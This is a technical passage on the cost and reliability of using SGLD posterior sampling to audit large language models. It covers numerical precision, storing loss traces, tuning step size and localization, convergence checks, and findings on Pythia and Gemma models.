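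The experts also receive less data at each step. In a minibatch of 32,768 tokens, the shared weights receive a gradient from every token, while an average expert receives one from 32,768 × 8/128 = 2,048 tokens. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so the expert's gradient is about four times as noisy relative to its size. Routing is rarely even, and an expert with a tenth of the average load receives only about 205 tokens. These may all come from one or two texts, and would then contain less independent information than the same number of tokens from many texts.

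The simplest remedy is to make the minibatch 16 times larger, so that an average expert receives 32,768 tokens. Sampling for the run with 2,000 draws would then process 31.5 billion tokens instead of 2.0 billion, and total compute would rise by 43%. The larger minibatch may be unnecessary, since SGLD adds noise deliberately and the extra gradient noise does little harm if it is small compared with the added noise. The runs on Pythia and Gemma 2 can't show whether it is needed, because those models are dense.

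A small component called the router scores the experts and picks the top eight for each token. When noise in the weights changes which expert ranks eighth, the token goes through different weights and its loss can jump. The gradient doesn't capture these jumps because it describes only smooth changes. An operator should therefore expect rougher loss traces than on a dense model of similar ability, and test this on a small mixture-of-experts model before paying for a large run.

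### When 16-bit numbers lose the update

Most developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of sizes but has only about two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, from about 0.00012 near 0.02 to 0.0078 just above 1. When a program adds an update smaller than half the gap to a weight and rounds to the nearest value, the weight stays the same.

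Wang's group used a step size ε of 10⁻⁷ and a localization strength γ of 50,000. The noise added at each step has a standard deviation of √ε, or about 0.00032. The localization term pulls each weight back toward its trained value by εγ/2, or 0.25%, of its distance from that value. At a distance of 0.0045, which is typical without the gradient, the pull is 0.000011, about 28 times smaller than the noise. The gradient moves a typical weight even less, by roughly 10⁻⁹ if its entries are about 0.0001. The pull and the gradient still shape the distribution because they push in a consistent direction, while the noise keeps changing direction.

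The table compares these movements with the gaps in bfloat16, for a program that adds everything together and rounds once.

| Size of weight | Gap between values | Noise ÷ gap | Pull ÷ gap | Steps that change the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00003 | 10 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 2.6 | 0.09 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.006 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.001 | None |

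For a weight of 0.02, the pull is less than a tenth of the gap between representable values, so rounding would erase it without the noise. The noise moves the weight to a random point between two representable values, and the pull slightly raises the chance that the weight rounds in the pull's direction. Over many steps, the average movement is almost exactly right. Rounding also adds some randomness, about 1% of the intended variance for a weight of 0.02 and 20% for a weight of 0.1.

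Larger weights move much less often. A weight of 0.3 moves about once in 500 steps, and a weight of 1 never moves. At 1, the gap between representable values is wider than the neighbourhood the chain should explore, and the run leaves weights of this size out of the posterior without an error message. They are probably a small minority in a large language model, but they may include the scale factors in normalization layers, which are often close to 1 and affect everything that passes through the layer.

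A more serious failure occurs if the program rounds twice, once after adding the pull and gradient and again after adding the noise. For a weight of 0.02, the first rounding removes the pull entirely until the weight has moved at least 0.024 from its trained value, more than five times the intended spread, and the gradient never has any effect. The chain becomes a random walk that moves each weight by about 0.017 in 3,000 steps. The losses still vary and the covariances still look plausible, but the data do not influence the draws. Gordon and colleagues deliberately removed the data term in a similar experiment, but they kept the pull.

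These figures assume a constant step size. In the published update rule, the average of squared gradients starts at 1, and a correction makes it larger still for the first steps. If the gradients are small, the actual step size starts at about a tenth of the nominal value, passes the nominal value after about 80 steps and ends near ten times the nominal value. The noise therefore grows from 0.0001 to 0.001 over the chain, and more of the larger weights begin to move as the noise grows. Wang's group trained the reward model in bfloat16 but did not report the number format for sampling, so a buyer who wants to repeat the run would need to ask.

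Kreer and colleagues ran a sampler in bfloat16 when comparing Pythia models of different sizes. Their step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gives noise of about 0.0022, seven times the nominal noise in the Gemma run. At that level, a weight just above 1 still moves on about 8% of steps. Sampling in 16 bits can therefore work for one run but fail for another with a smaller step size.

Keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights solves most of this. Near 0.02, adjacent 32-bit values are about two billionths apart, which is easily fine enough to preserve both the pull and the noise. The copy takes up four bytes per parameter, or 20 of the 73 GPUs for the trillion-parameter model. The forward pass still uses weights rounded to bfloat16, but for a weight of 0.02 that has moved by 0.0045, this rounding changes the movement by less than 1%.

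Rounding to 8 bits for cheaper measurement is riskier. In a common 8-bit format with three fraction bits, the gap between representable values near 0.02 is about 0.002, so the rounding error is typically 13% of the movement. Near 0.1 the gap is 0.008, which is larger than the movement. An inference server set up for 8-bit weights is therefore safe for measuring draws only if the operator first checks its losses against a 16-bit version.

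### Sampling with fewer bits

Some research suggests that SGLD tolerates low precision better than training does, provided the master weights keep full precision. Zhang, Wilson and De Sa (2022) proved in *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that, when the loss is bowl-shaped, SGLD's rounding error shrinks with the square of the gap between adjacent representable numbers, while ordinary gradient descent's shrinks only in proportion to the gap. Sampling should therefore need about half as many bits for the same accuracy. When they tested a simple classifier of handwritten digits, SGLD needed 6 fractional bits to match its full-precision result, and gradient descent needed 10.

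Problems arise when the master weights also have low precision. One common technique is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. d9d's software documentation page *Stochastic Optimizers* describes a bfloat16 version that preserves the expected value, so small updates don't stall. However, the random rounding adds variance. With the nominal noise of the Gemma run, a weight just above 1 would rarely move, but each move would be a jump of 0.0078, and the variance per step would be about 20 times too large.

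Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when they sampled from a standard normal distribution using 8-bit numbers. The samples had the right mean but too much spread, and the error grew as the step size shrank, whereas SGLD normally becomes more accurate with smaller steps. They correct this by choosing among neighbouring representable values with probabilities that reproduce the intended mean and variance. This takes very little computation compared with computing a gradient.

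The correction helped, but not enough to replace full-precision master weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the error rate was 4.65% with 32-bit numbers and 4.58% with 8-bit numbers plus full-precision master weights. With everything in 8 bits, it was 5.85% without the correction and 5.51% with it. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the researchers could not get reasonable results with low-precision master weights, and they thought tuning might be the problem.

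These experiments used small networks and simulated the 8-bit arithmetic in software. They also measured the accuracy of predictions averaged over many draws, whereas a BIF or a susceptibility is a covariance and depends directly on how far the draws spread. Excess variance could therefore distort a covariance even if it hardly affects an average prediction. Full-precision master weights increase memory use by less than half, so an operator has little reason to omit them on a run that costs $86,000 or more.

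### Storing the losses

A run mainly produces loss traces. According to *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, the documentation for the public sampling library devinterp, the user supplies a function that returns one loss for each token in a text except the first. A run with 2,000 draws and 100 million tokens therefore records 200 billion losses. At two bytes each, they take up 400 GB, which fits on a single disk.

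Two bytes per value are enough only if the program stores the difference between each token's loss and its loss at the trained weights, rather than the raw loss. Between 2 and 4, where many token losses lie, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.016 apart. If a token's loss varies by 0.005 from draw to draw, the program may store the same raw loss every time, making the computed covariance zero. Differences avoid this problem because they are small, and bfloat16 values are closer together near zero. The program should also compute the model's final scores for each possible next token in 32 bits, because bfloat16 scores near 20 are 0.125 apart, and this rounding can hide the changes that the run is meant to detect.

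Traces are much smaller if they store one loss per text instead of one per token. Wang's group recorded one loss per comparison, so their 74,508 training comparisons and 400 draws fit in about 120 MB, even at four bytes per loss. When Kreer's group fine-tuned a small language model, they tried both averaging the token losses within each text before computing the BIF and computing the BIF for every pair of tokens before averaging the results. Both methods predicted the effects of retraining equally well, but averaging first was orders of magnitude faster. An auditor who only wants to rank documents can therefore store just the averages, but can't later find out from them which words in a document mattered.

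The full table of influences between 100 million tokens would have 10¹⁶ entries. At two bytes each, they would take up 20 petabytes (a petabyte, or PB, is a thousand terabytes), which is 50,000 times as much as the traces. The table would contain no extra information, because the program can calculate any entry from two traces of 2,000 numbers each. To find the influence of every token on one query, the program reads the 400 GB of traces once, which takes under two minutes at an assumed 5 GB per second.

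An auditor with only a few fixed queries may not need to store the traces. Kreer's group point out that a program can update its covariance estimates after each draw and discard the losses. With 15 measured quantities, as in one experiment by Wang's group, the program stores a few dozen numbers per training token instead of 2,000. But the auditor can then no longer pair the training data with any other quantity or compare the early and late parts of a chain, and a saving of less than 400 GB is too small to justify that.

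### Saving draws or running the chains again

Suppose that, after the run, someone discovers a harmful answer that was not in the measurement set, and the auditor wants to know which of the 100 million training tokens support it. The program must then compute the loss on that answer at the same 2,000 draws used for the training losses, which is possible only if the draws were saved or can be reproduced.

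Each draw from the trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, so all 2,000 take up 4 PB. The table shows the cost of storing these draws and the other data an operator might keep, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

| What the operator keeps | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Loss traces for 100 million tokens | 400 GB | $8 |
| Final state of four chains | 32 TB | $640 |
| Weights from 154 training checkpoints | 308 TB | $6,200 |
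| All 2,000 draws | 4 PB | $80,000 |
| Full token-by-token influence table | 20 PB | $400,000 |

Reproducing the draws costs far less than storing them. The sampling steps take about 820 GPU-hours, or $2,500 at $3 per GPU-hour, which is roughly the price of storing the draws for one day. Reproducing a draw also need not be slower than reading a saved one. On 73 GPUs at training speed, the 30 steps between draws take about 20 seconds, and storage would have to deliver 100 GB per second to read a saved draw in that time.

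However, the new chain must match the old one exactly. A covariance pairs two losses from the same draw, so the auditor can't combine the old training losses with a loss from different draws, even if both sets of draws come from the same posterior. The operator has to record the random seeds, minibatch order, software version and GPU layout. Even then, GPUs may add numbers in a different order between runs, and the tiny rounding differences can grow over thousands of steps. In a mixture-of-experts model, one such difference can route a token to a different expert.

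If the chains don't match, the operator has to measure all 100 million training tokens again, and answering the new question costs $86,000 instead of about $2,500. Testing exact replay on a short chain before the main run is therefore worthwhile. During a replay, the program can measure a few of the original texts again and compare their losses with the stored traces to check right away whether the draws are the same.

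An auditor will also need fewer replays if they measure more text the first time. Adding a million tokens of possible queries to a measurement set of 100 million raises the cost by about 1%. A million tokens is enough for a thousand test answers of a thousand tokens each, which covers most of the behaviours the auditor can think of in advance.

The final state of each chain is worth keeping if the operator might want more draws later, because it lets the chain continue from where it stopped. This state consists of the master weights and the average of squared gradients, and takes up 8 TB per chain.

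Storing training checkpoints is more important than storing draws, because a developer can't recreate a checkpoint without repeating the training. A chain can start from the weights alone, which take up 2 TB per checkpoint. A developer can therefore delete the other 12 TB, which hold the master weights and averages that Adam needs to resume training. Keeping the weights from 154 checkpoints, as many as the Pythia study used, costs about $74,000 a year. A developer who wants to find out later when a behaviour appeared has to decide to keep these checkpoints before training starts.

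## Choosing the settings and detecting a failed run

A posterior-sampling program returns a full table of losses even when its chains never reach their target distribution. Whether they reach it depends on the loss and its data, the step size, the inverse temperature, the localization strength, the burn-in, and the number of chains and draws. Researchers still choose several of these by trial and error, and the localization strengths in published runs differ by a factor of more than a million.

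### The loss and the data

For a model trained to imitate data, the operator can use the developer's training loss for sampling. Wang and colleagues did this with their reward model. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of preference labels, so at β = 1 their posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

The way a program averages the loss also matters, because it changes the meaning of nβ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* scored only closing brackets, about a third of the positions in its texts, but divided the total loss by the number of all positions. Its nβ of 1.77 was therefore equivalent to about 0.6 with the loss averaged over brackets alone. Comparing nβ between two runs requires knowing what each one averaged over.

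Models finished by reinforcement learning raise a harder problem because their weights are no longer at a minimum of the loss on any training text. In that stage, the developer rewards good answers instead of supplying text to imitate. If the operator samples against the pre-training loss, the gradient moves the chain back toward a model without the later training, and the loss can fall below its starting value. The LLC estimate may then be negative, which makes no sense for a count of constrained directions. The Pythia-1B study calculates this for a single weight with a bowl-shaped loss. With a curvature of 1 and with nβ and γ both at 1,000, the estimate turns negative once the minimum is more than 0.026 away from the trained weight.

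One remedy is to have the trained model write answers and use the ordinary next-token loss on those. On average, this loss is lowest at the trained weights, because no other distribution predicts the model's answers better than its own. The Pythia-1B study instead measures how far the altered model's predictions depart from the original's, which is also lowest at the trained weights. Generating fresh text for every step would increase the arithmetic needed for posterior sampling by about a third, and the running time by more, since models generate text less efficiently than they read it.

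This changes what the BIF measures. The covariance formula still holds for a training example outside the sampling loss, but it now estimates the effect of adding a little of that example to the loss while the model's present behaviour constrains the weights. The estimate is therefore more relevant to further fine-tuning than to the original training.

Sampling against the reward is also possible in principle, but each step would require generating and scoring new answers, and the resulting gradients are noisy. The reward is not the log-likelihood of a dataset, so theorems about Bayesian posteriors do not directly apply. Auditing the reward model, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids these problems but doesn't cover what the chatbot learned while training against that model.

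### Step size, inverse temperature and localization

A simple case shows what these three settings do. Suppose the loss rises by ½μu² when the weights move a distance u in some direction, where μ is the curvature. The data and the pull together restrain the chain with strength κ = nβμ + γ, so the intended variance of u is 1/κ.

In a direction with curvature κ, where the correct variance is 1/κ, SGLD with step size ε and exact gradients gives a variance of 1/κ divided by (1 − εκ/4). At εκ = 1 the variance is a third too large, and at εκ = 4 the chain diverges. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the step size. A smaller step is more accurate, but the chain needs proportionally more steps to move the same distance.

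The inverse temperature affects which directions the data outweigh the pull in, because they do so only where the curvature is greater than γ/nβ. That threshold is about 167 in the Gemma run and 10 in Kreer and colleagues' benchmark on Pythia models of different sizes. Raising nβ lowers the threshold, so the data outweigh the pull in more directions, but it also raises κ in the steepest direction and so requires a smaller step.

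Stronger localization, by contrast, reduces the compute needed. A larger γ narrows the neighbourhood, so the chain can explore it in fewer steps, but fewer directions respond to the data. In the extreme case, the draws come from a plain Gaussian around the trained weights, and the covariance of two losses is roughly the dot product of their gradients divided by γ. Gradient similarity computes that dot product directly, without the time and noise of sampling.

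### How many steps a chain needs

In a direction where the loss is flat, only the pull and the noise act, and the SGLD update becomes

uₜ₊₁ = (1 − εγ/2)·uₜ + √ε·ηₜ

Each step keeps a fraction 1 − εγ/2 of the current displacement. After t steps the chain retains about exp(−εγt/2) of where it began, which falls to 37% after

2/(εγ) steps.

The relaxation time is t = 2/(εγ). When sampling starts from the trained weights, the variance grows as (1/γ)·(1 − exp(−εγt)), so it reaches 86% of its intended value after one relaxation time and 98% after two.

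| Run | ε | γ | Relaxation time (steps) | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreer and colleagues, benchmark across model sizes | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 1,333 | 500 |
| Kreer and colleagues, related words in Pythia-2.8B | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7,000 | 357 | 1,000, after 100 discarded |
| Kreer and colleagues, retraining test on Pythia-14M | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 | 20 | 300, after 150 discarded |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma reward model | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 400 | 3,000 |
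| Pythia-1B sweep, one attention head | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 6.7 million | 160 |

In the benchmark across model sizes, each chain stopped after little more than a third of a relaxation time. The variance in a flat direction averaged about 30% of its intended value over the 500 draws and had reached 53% by the end. The Pythia-2.8B chains ran much longer, for almost three relaxation times. In the Pythia-1B sweep, the pull had almost no effect, and the weights drifted under the noise.

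Slow exploration of perfectly flat directions would do little harm, because moving along them doesn't change any loss. But the sampler relaxes almost as slowly along every direction with a curvature well below γ/nβ, and moving along those directions can still change the loss on individual examples.

Measurements in the Pythia-1B study agree with the formula. For a run of 160 steps with γ = 100, the formula predicts that raising the step size from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ multiplies the distance moved by 2.32. The measured median displacements were 2.96 and 6.88 times the typical size of a weight, a ratio of 2.32.

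These relaxation times are for plain SGLD. Preconditioning changes each weight's step size, and the relaxation time shrinks as the step size grows. In the Gemma run, small gradients would raise the step size to about ten times its nominal value, so the relaxation time would fall from 400 steps to about 40. A similar increase would cut the benchmark's relaxation time from 1,333 steps to about 133, and chains of 500 steps would then be long enough. An operator should therefore log the step sizes the program actually used and compute the relaxation time from them.

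The formula also shows why the theoretically recommended inverse temperature, nβ = n/log n, is impractical when n is the size of a whole pre-training corpus. Researchers have used this setting with datasets of up to a million examples, but for 15 trillion training tokens nβ is about 5 × 10¹¹. If the steepest curvature is 1, keeping εκ at 1 requires a step size of 2 × 10⁻¹². At a γ of 50,000, one relaxation time is then 20 million steps. With 32,768 tokens per step, a single chain would use about 4% of the model's training compute to run for one relaxation time.

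### Burn-in, chains and draws

Three relaxation times is a cautious length for the burn-in. At the benchmark's nominal settings, that is 4,000 steps per chain, or 524 million tokens for four chains. This burn-in would add less than 1% to the cost of the $86,000 run with 2,000 draws over 100 million tokens, but for an LLC estimate that normally takes 26 million tokens, it would add about 20 times the original compute.

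Skipping the burn-in can make the estimates wrong even when it barely changes how they rank the components. In the Pythia-1B sweep, the average loss was higher in the second half of the retained draws than in the first for 90.5% of the single-component estimates. Using only the retained draws instead of every step typically made the estimates 1.89 times as large. The two methods still ranked the components almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.994.

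The operator can run several chains to check whether they agree. The usual statistic, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one, and a value near 1 means they match. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would carry as much information as the correlated draws in the chains. For the slower, more exact sampler in the Pythia-1B study, the researchers required four chains, an R̂ below 1.01 and an effective sample size of at least 400. All 288 distributions in their main comparison passed. In a harder sweep over temperatures, both distributions in a matched pair passed in 405 of 630 cases. The failures were concentrated at high nβ, where the steepest directions force small steps, and in the widest neighbourhoods.

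R̂ is too lenient when every SGLD chain starts from the trained weights, because the chains can agree just by staying near their starting point. The exact sampler avoided this by starting each chain from its own random point in the neighbourhood. Chains should also use different minibatches, or they will share errors that R̂ can't detect.

With N independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses has a typical error of about 1/√N. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Applied to the measurement set of 100 million tokens on the model with 100 billion active parameters, the trade looks like this:

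| Independent draws | Typical error in a correlation | Price at training speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | $4,300 |
| 400 | 0.05 | $17,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | $86,000 |
| 8,000 | 0.011 | $344,000 |

Small errors matter when an auditor searches for the most influential examples. If 74,508 examples had no real connection to a query, and each one's correlation with the query were estimated from 400 independent draws, the largest estimate would be about 0.2 by chance.

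Draws from one chain are rarely independent. When two losses vary along a slowly relaxing direction, a chain gives about one independent draw of their covariance per relaxation time. The 2,000 draws in the benchmark across model sizes then amount to only one or two independent draws, and the 5,000 draws from Pythia-2.8B to about 14. These counts are a worst case at the nominal step sizes, because losses that vary mainly along steep directions fluctuate faster.

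Kreer and colleagues measured at every step, so neighbouring draws were nearly identical. An operator with a large measurement set can get more information from each measurement pass by spacing the draws out. Measuring 100 million tokens takes as much compute as about 1,000 sampling steps, so increasing the gap between draws from 30 steps to 60 raises total compute by only 3%. If the relaxation time is a few hundred steps, the same 2,000 passes then provide up to twice as much information.

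### A benchmark with known answers

No formula gives the true LLC of a language model, so *From Global to Local* tests samplers on deep linear networks, whose exact LLC is known. These networks only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Many different sets of matrices have the same product, which creates the kind of flat directions that make ordinary networks hard to sample.

Hitchcock and Hoogland generated networks of random depth and width, with weights that already solved the task perfectly, and estimated the LLC at those weights. They did this for 100 learning problems per setting, in size classes from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each estimate used the last 10% of a single 50,000-step chain. They compared plain SGLD with a version that scales steps by an average of squared gradients (RMSProp), a version that also averages the gradients themselves (Adam), and two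 samplers with momentum.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions tolerate a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked two networks in the right order. Their lead in accuracy was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million.

The RMSProp version also failed more visibly than the Adam version. When the step size was too large, its loss traces spiked and its LLC estimates were orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the number of parameters. The Adam version degraded gradually, with no obvious sign of failure in its traces. This is a good reason for a buyer to prefer RMSProp, since the true LLC of a frontier model won't be known. Similarly, in a test on attention heads in a small transformer, the RMSProp version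 returned invalid numbers when the step was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong ones.

The main tests used networks whose weights had as many flat directions as possible. On small networks (up to about 10,000 parameters) with more typical solutions, both preconditioned samplers systematically overestimated the LLC, and the researchers have no explanation. Plain SGLD did well on these typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at the flattest ones. In larger networks, the true LLC of typical solutions is infeasible to compute, so nobody knows whether the overestimate persists.

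The benchmark is good evidence that SGLD can recover real local geometry, but it tests only the LLC, not the covariances used to compute a BIF or susceptibility. Deep linear networks also lack some of the flatness that other networks can have. The benchmark's chains are far longer than those in most language-model runs. On the model with 100 billion active parameters, 50,000 steps of 32,768 tokens would cost about $2,000, compared with $33 for the short LLC estimate.

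### A test against retraining

The most direct check on the BIF is to retrain a model on different data and compare the results with the BIF's predictions. Kreer and colleagues did this with Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, and recorded its loss on 256 other passages. For each retrained model, they predicted these losses by adding up the estimated influence of every passage in its half. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

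| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC, a standard approximation to classical influence functions. It also scored below gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. The standard deviations are about as large as the gap. But if they describe the spread across the 100 retrained models, as the definition of the score suggests, each average is accurate to about 0.01, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

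The BIF's score was also the best result from a wide search over settings. An auditor would not normally have the retrained models to guide such a search. The same group's tests on a small image classifier were more encouraging. The BIF roughly matched EK-FAC there, and with 100 burn-in steps its score stayed stable across a wide range of nβ and γ as long as the loss trace converged.

Kreer and colleagues attribute the language-model result to the "current immaturity of SGLD sampling practice" and expect better samplers and settings to close the gap. They may be right. A shortage of independent draws is a more plausible cause than short chains, because this test had a nominal relaxation time of only 20 steps and its chains had time to spread out. By the rule of one independent draw per relaxation time, the 1,200 draws were equivalent to about 60 independent ones, which gives a typical error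 of 0.13 in each correlation. Repeating the test with ten times as many steps between draws would show whether the shortage explains the gap.

A buyer could commission the same test on the model under audit. Fine-tuning the model with 100 billion active parameters 100 times on half of 4,096 passages takes 210 million tokens of training, or about $260 at training speed. Computing the BIF for these passages with the published settings would cost about $2,500. Engineers' time would cost more than the computing, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of an $86,000 run. The test would show whether the BIF computed with these settings predicts anything about this model. It would not validate influence estimates for pre-training data, which nobody can check by retraining at this scale.

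### Weights that move too far

Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, raise a more basic objection in their Pythia-1B study, published in November 2026. They asked whether the components that carry out a computation are also the ones whose weights the data constrain most tightly. In their task, the model reads nested brackets and must predict the next closing bracket. A simple algorithm solves this task, so the researchers knew what information the model needed to track. By removing and replacing the outputs of components, they found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers carry out most of the computation.

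They then defined a region around the trained weights in which the model still behaves the same. Inside it, accuracy changes by no more than two percentage points, the predicted probabilities stay close to the original ones, and no group of weights moves by more than half its typical size. To check whether SGLD chains stay inside this region, they ran two chains for each of 24 combinations of checkpoint and network part. The last column gives the loss on closing brackets when the chain altered the whole final model, whose original loss was 1.38.

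| Settings | Median movement ÷ typical weight | Chains ending inside the region | Loss of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their main sweep: nβ = 1.77, γ = 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard: ε = 10⁻⁵, nβ = 636, γ = 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard with larger steps: ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Tight: ε = 10⁻⁷, γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The main sweep damaged the model so badly that it predicted barely better than chance. Its loss in the table is 10.56, while guessing uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 tokens gives 10.83. The gradient term in a typical update was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise, but removing it still raised the loss to 11.59.

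The public sampling library's standard settings failed differently. The chains fine-tuned the model on the brackets, so the loss often fell below its starting value. At least 21 of the 24 LLC estimates were negative, with a median of −172 at the smaller step size.

Keeping the movement to 5% of a typical weight would require a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the gradient term is negligible, so the chain samples only from the Gaussian that γ controls. Ji, Wang and Sun conclude that tuning the chain cannot solve the problem. In their measurements, they reject or exclude draws outside the region. Inside it, a curvature calculation gave almost the same LLC estimate without sampling.

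The larger published runs lie between these extremes. The figures for Pythia-1B imply a typical weight of about 0.024. If Gemma's weights are similar, the intended spread of 0.0045 in the Gemma chains moved them by roughly 19% of their size. In the Pythia experiments, when single components were moved by 20%, all the draws stayed inside the region in only 52% of cases. The Gemma run changed the whole model at once, so its predictions may well have shifted by more. The width of the neighbourhood for a γ of 300 is more than twice the size of a typical weight.

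### What defenders of the method can answer

How strongly the pull can hold the weights in place without overwhelming the data depends on nβ. The Pythia study raised γ without raising nβ in proportion. Multiplying both by the same factor shrinks the neighbourhood while keeping the balance between data and pull. Dividing the step size by that factor also keeps the relaxation time, in steps, the same. However, minibatch noise then grows relative to the noise SGLD adds, so the minibatches must grow too, and the smaller steps need higher numerical precision. The study's results suggest that this is difficult in practice. Even with exact gradients, many of its chains failed the convergence checks once nβ reached 100,000, although longer chains might have passed.

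A second answer is that a measurement can be useful without being local. In the Pythia-1B sweep, estimates from chains that had left the region still tracked how well the model represented the distance to the last open bracket as training progressed. The median correlation over training was 0.46 after controlling for the model's loss, weight size and training step, and none of the strictly local measures tracked this representation. But changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next were almost unrelated (correlation 0.02), so the link may be only a shared trend. An auditor who relies on such estimates is using an empirical indicator whose connection to the theory is unclear.

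Watanabe proved in 2013 that the LLC estimator is correct on average as the dataset grows without limit, provided the weights stay inside a bounded region and β falls as 1/log n. Real runs use a finite nβ, and a Gaussian pull instead of a hard boundary. *From Global to Local* also shows that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD don't apply to deep linear networks with more than one layer, because the gradient grows too fast far from the solution. So the good benchmark results don't yet have a theoretical explanation.

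The covariance identity behind the BIF and susceptibilities is more robust because it is exact for any posterior of this form, however wide. Wang and colleagues cite Elliott and Murfet (2026) for a detailed treatment in neural networks. The identity does not help if the chain stops before it reaches that posterior, or if the posterior consists mostly of broken models.

### Warning signs

Most failures show up in data that the run records anyway. Two further checks are worth paying for, the retraining test described above and a repeat of the run with nβ at zero and the same random noise. With a measurement set of about a million tokens, the repeat would cost about $3,300 on the model with 100 billion active parameters. The operator should also log how far the weights move relative to their typical size, and how much the altered model's predictions differ from the original's.

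| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes or invalid numbers in the loss trace, or an LLC above half the number of weights | The step size is too large | Halve it and run again |
| A negative LLC | The chain found a lower loss than the trained weights have | Sample against the model's own answers, or strengthen the localization |
| An average loss near that of uniform guessing | The noise has destroyed the model | Raise γ and nβ together and reduce the step size |
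| A different average loss in the first and second half of the retained draws | The burn-in is too short | Continue the chains and discard more draws |
| Different top-ranked examples from different chains | The run has too few independent draws | Take more steps between draws, then more draws |
| Almost the same ranking with nβ at zero | The data have little effect on the chain | Raise nβ, or use gradient similarity instead |
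| A different ranking when γ or nβ doubles | The result depends on the tuning | Don't act on it until a retraining test supports one setting |

For the last check, a good target is the result from the exact sampler in the Pythia-1B study. When the researchers changed the neighbourhood width or the inverse temperature by a factor of two, the new rankings of 18 components correlated with the old ones at 0.975 or higher.

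## What completed runs have found

Whether a sound run is worth the money depends on what it finds that a cheaper method would miss. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on small models, where they can check the results in other ways. The largest applications so far are a backdoor detector, tested on models of up to eight billion parameters, and the run on the nine-billion-parameter reward model.

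### Attention heads in a two-layer transformer

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated a separate LLC for each attention head in their three-million-parameter transformer, varying one head at a time, and repeated the estimates throughout training. They also sorted the heads by behaviour. Some heads attend to the previous token or the current one. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same continuation will follow. The remaining heads mostly memorise common token sequences, which the researchers call multigrams.

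A standard clustering algorithm, given only the LLC curves over training, grouped the heads into the same types that the researchers had already identified with less compute, by recording where each head attends and which predictions get worse without it. Heads that follow a simple rule had lower LLCs, and among the memorising heads, those with higher LLCs tended to have memorised more sequences.

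The researchers also discovered that the model's two induction heads finished training with almost equal LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. They expected this head to specialise in patterns common in code. When they switched it off, the predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

The other finding was that the LLCs of the memorising heads in the first layer began to fall partway through training. This happened when the LLCs were measured on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple sequences. The researchers suspected that these heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting heads in the second layer. They tested this on nested brackets by disrupting what the first-layer heads pass to a second-layer head that matches brackets. The disruption began to increase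 the loss at about the point in training where the LLC curves had suggested a change.

In both cases the LLC suggested where to look, and ordinary interventions provided the evidence. Both also relied on estimates from many checkpoints. The researchers write that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final model alone, so an auditor with only the final weights could not expect the same results.

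### Text patterns in Pythia-14M

The main result of *Towards Spectroscopy* needed only one checkpoint of Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text and computed each token's susceptibility for every attention head. They then used a clustering algorithm to find groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities across the heads.

It found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used for emphasis in formatted text. The letters h, u and y shared a cluster when they appeared as variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters contained months and seasons, opening quotation marks, or the ends of web-page tags. Nobody had specified these patterns in advance. In a random sample of 30 clusters, the researchers judged that most had a single theme fitting more than 90% of their members.

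They compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature from autoencoders that other researchers had trained on a larger Pythia model. The matches show that the clusters are not just an accident of the sampling, but also that an existing tool could have found roughly half of them. The other half may include patterns that the autoencoders missed, but the comparison can't establish this because an autoencoder describes a token with several features at once, while the clustering puts each token in one group.

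The patterns are mostly grammar, punctuation, mathematics and markup, which is about what a model this small can learn. They stayed coherent when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, but clustering them directly produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder and distances between the lists get noisier as models grow. Either would be a problem for using the same procedure on a frontier model.

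### Choosing which algorithm a model learns

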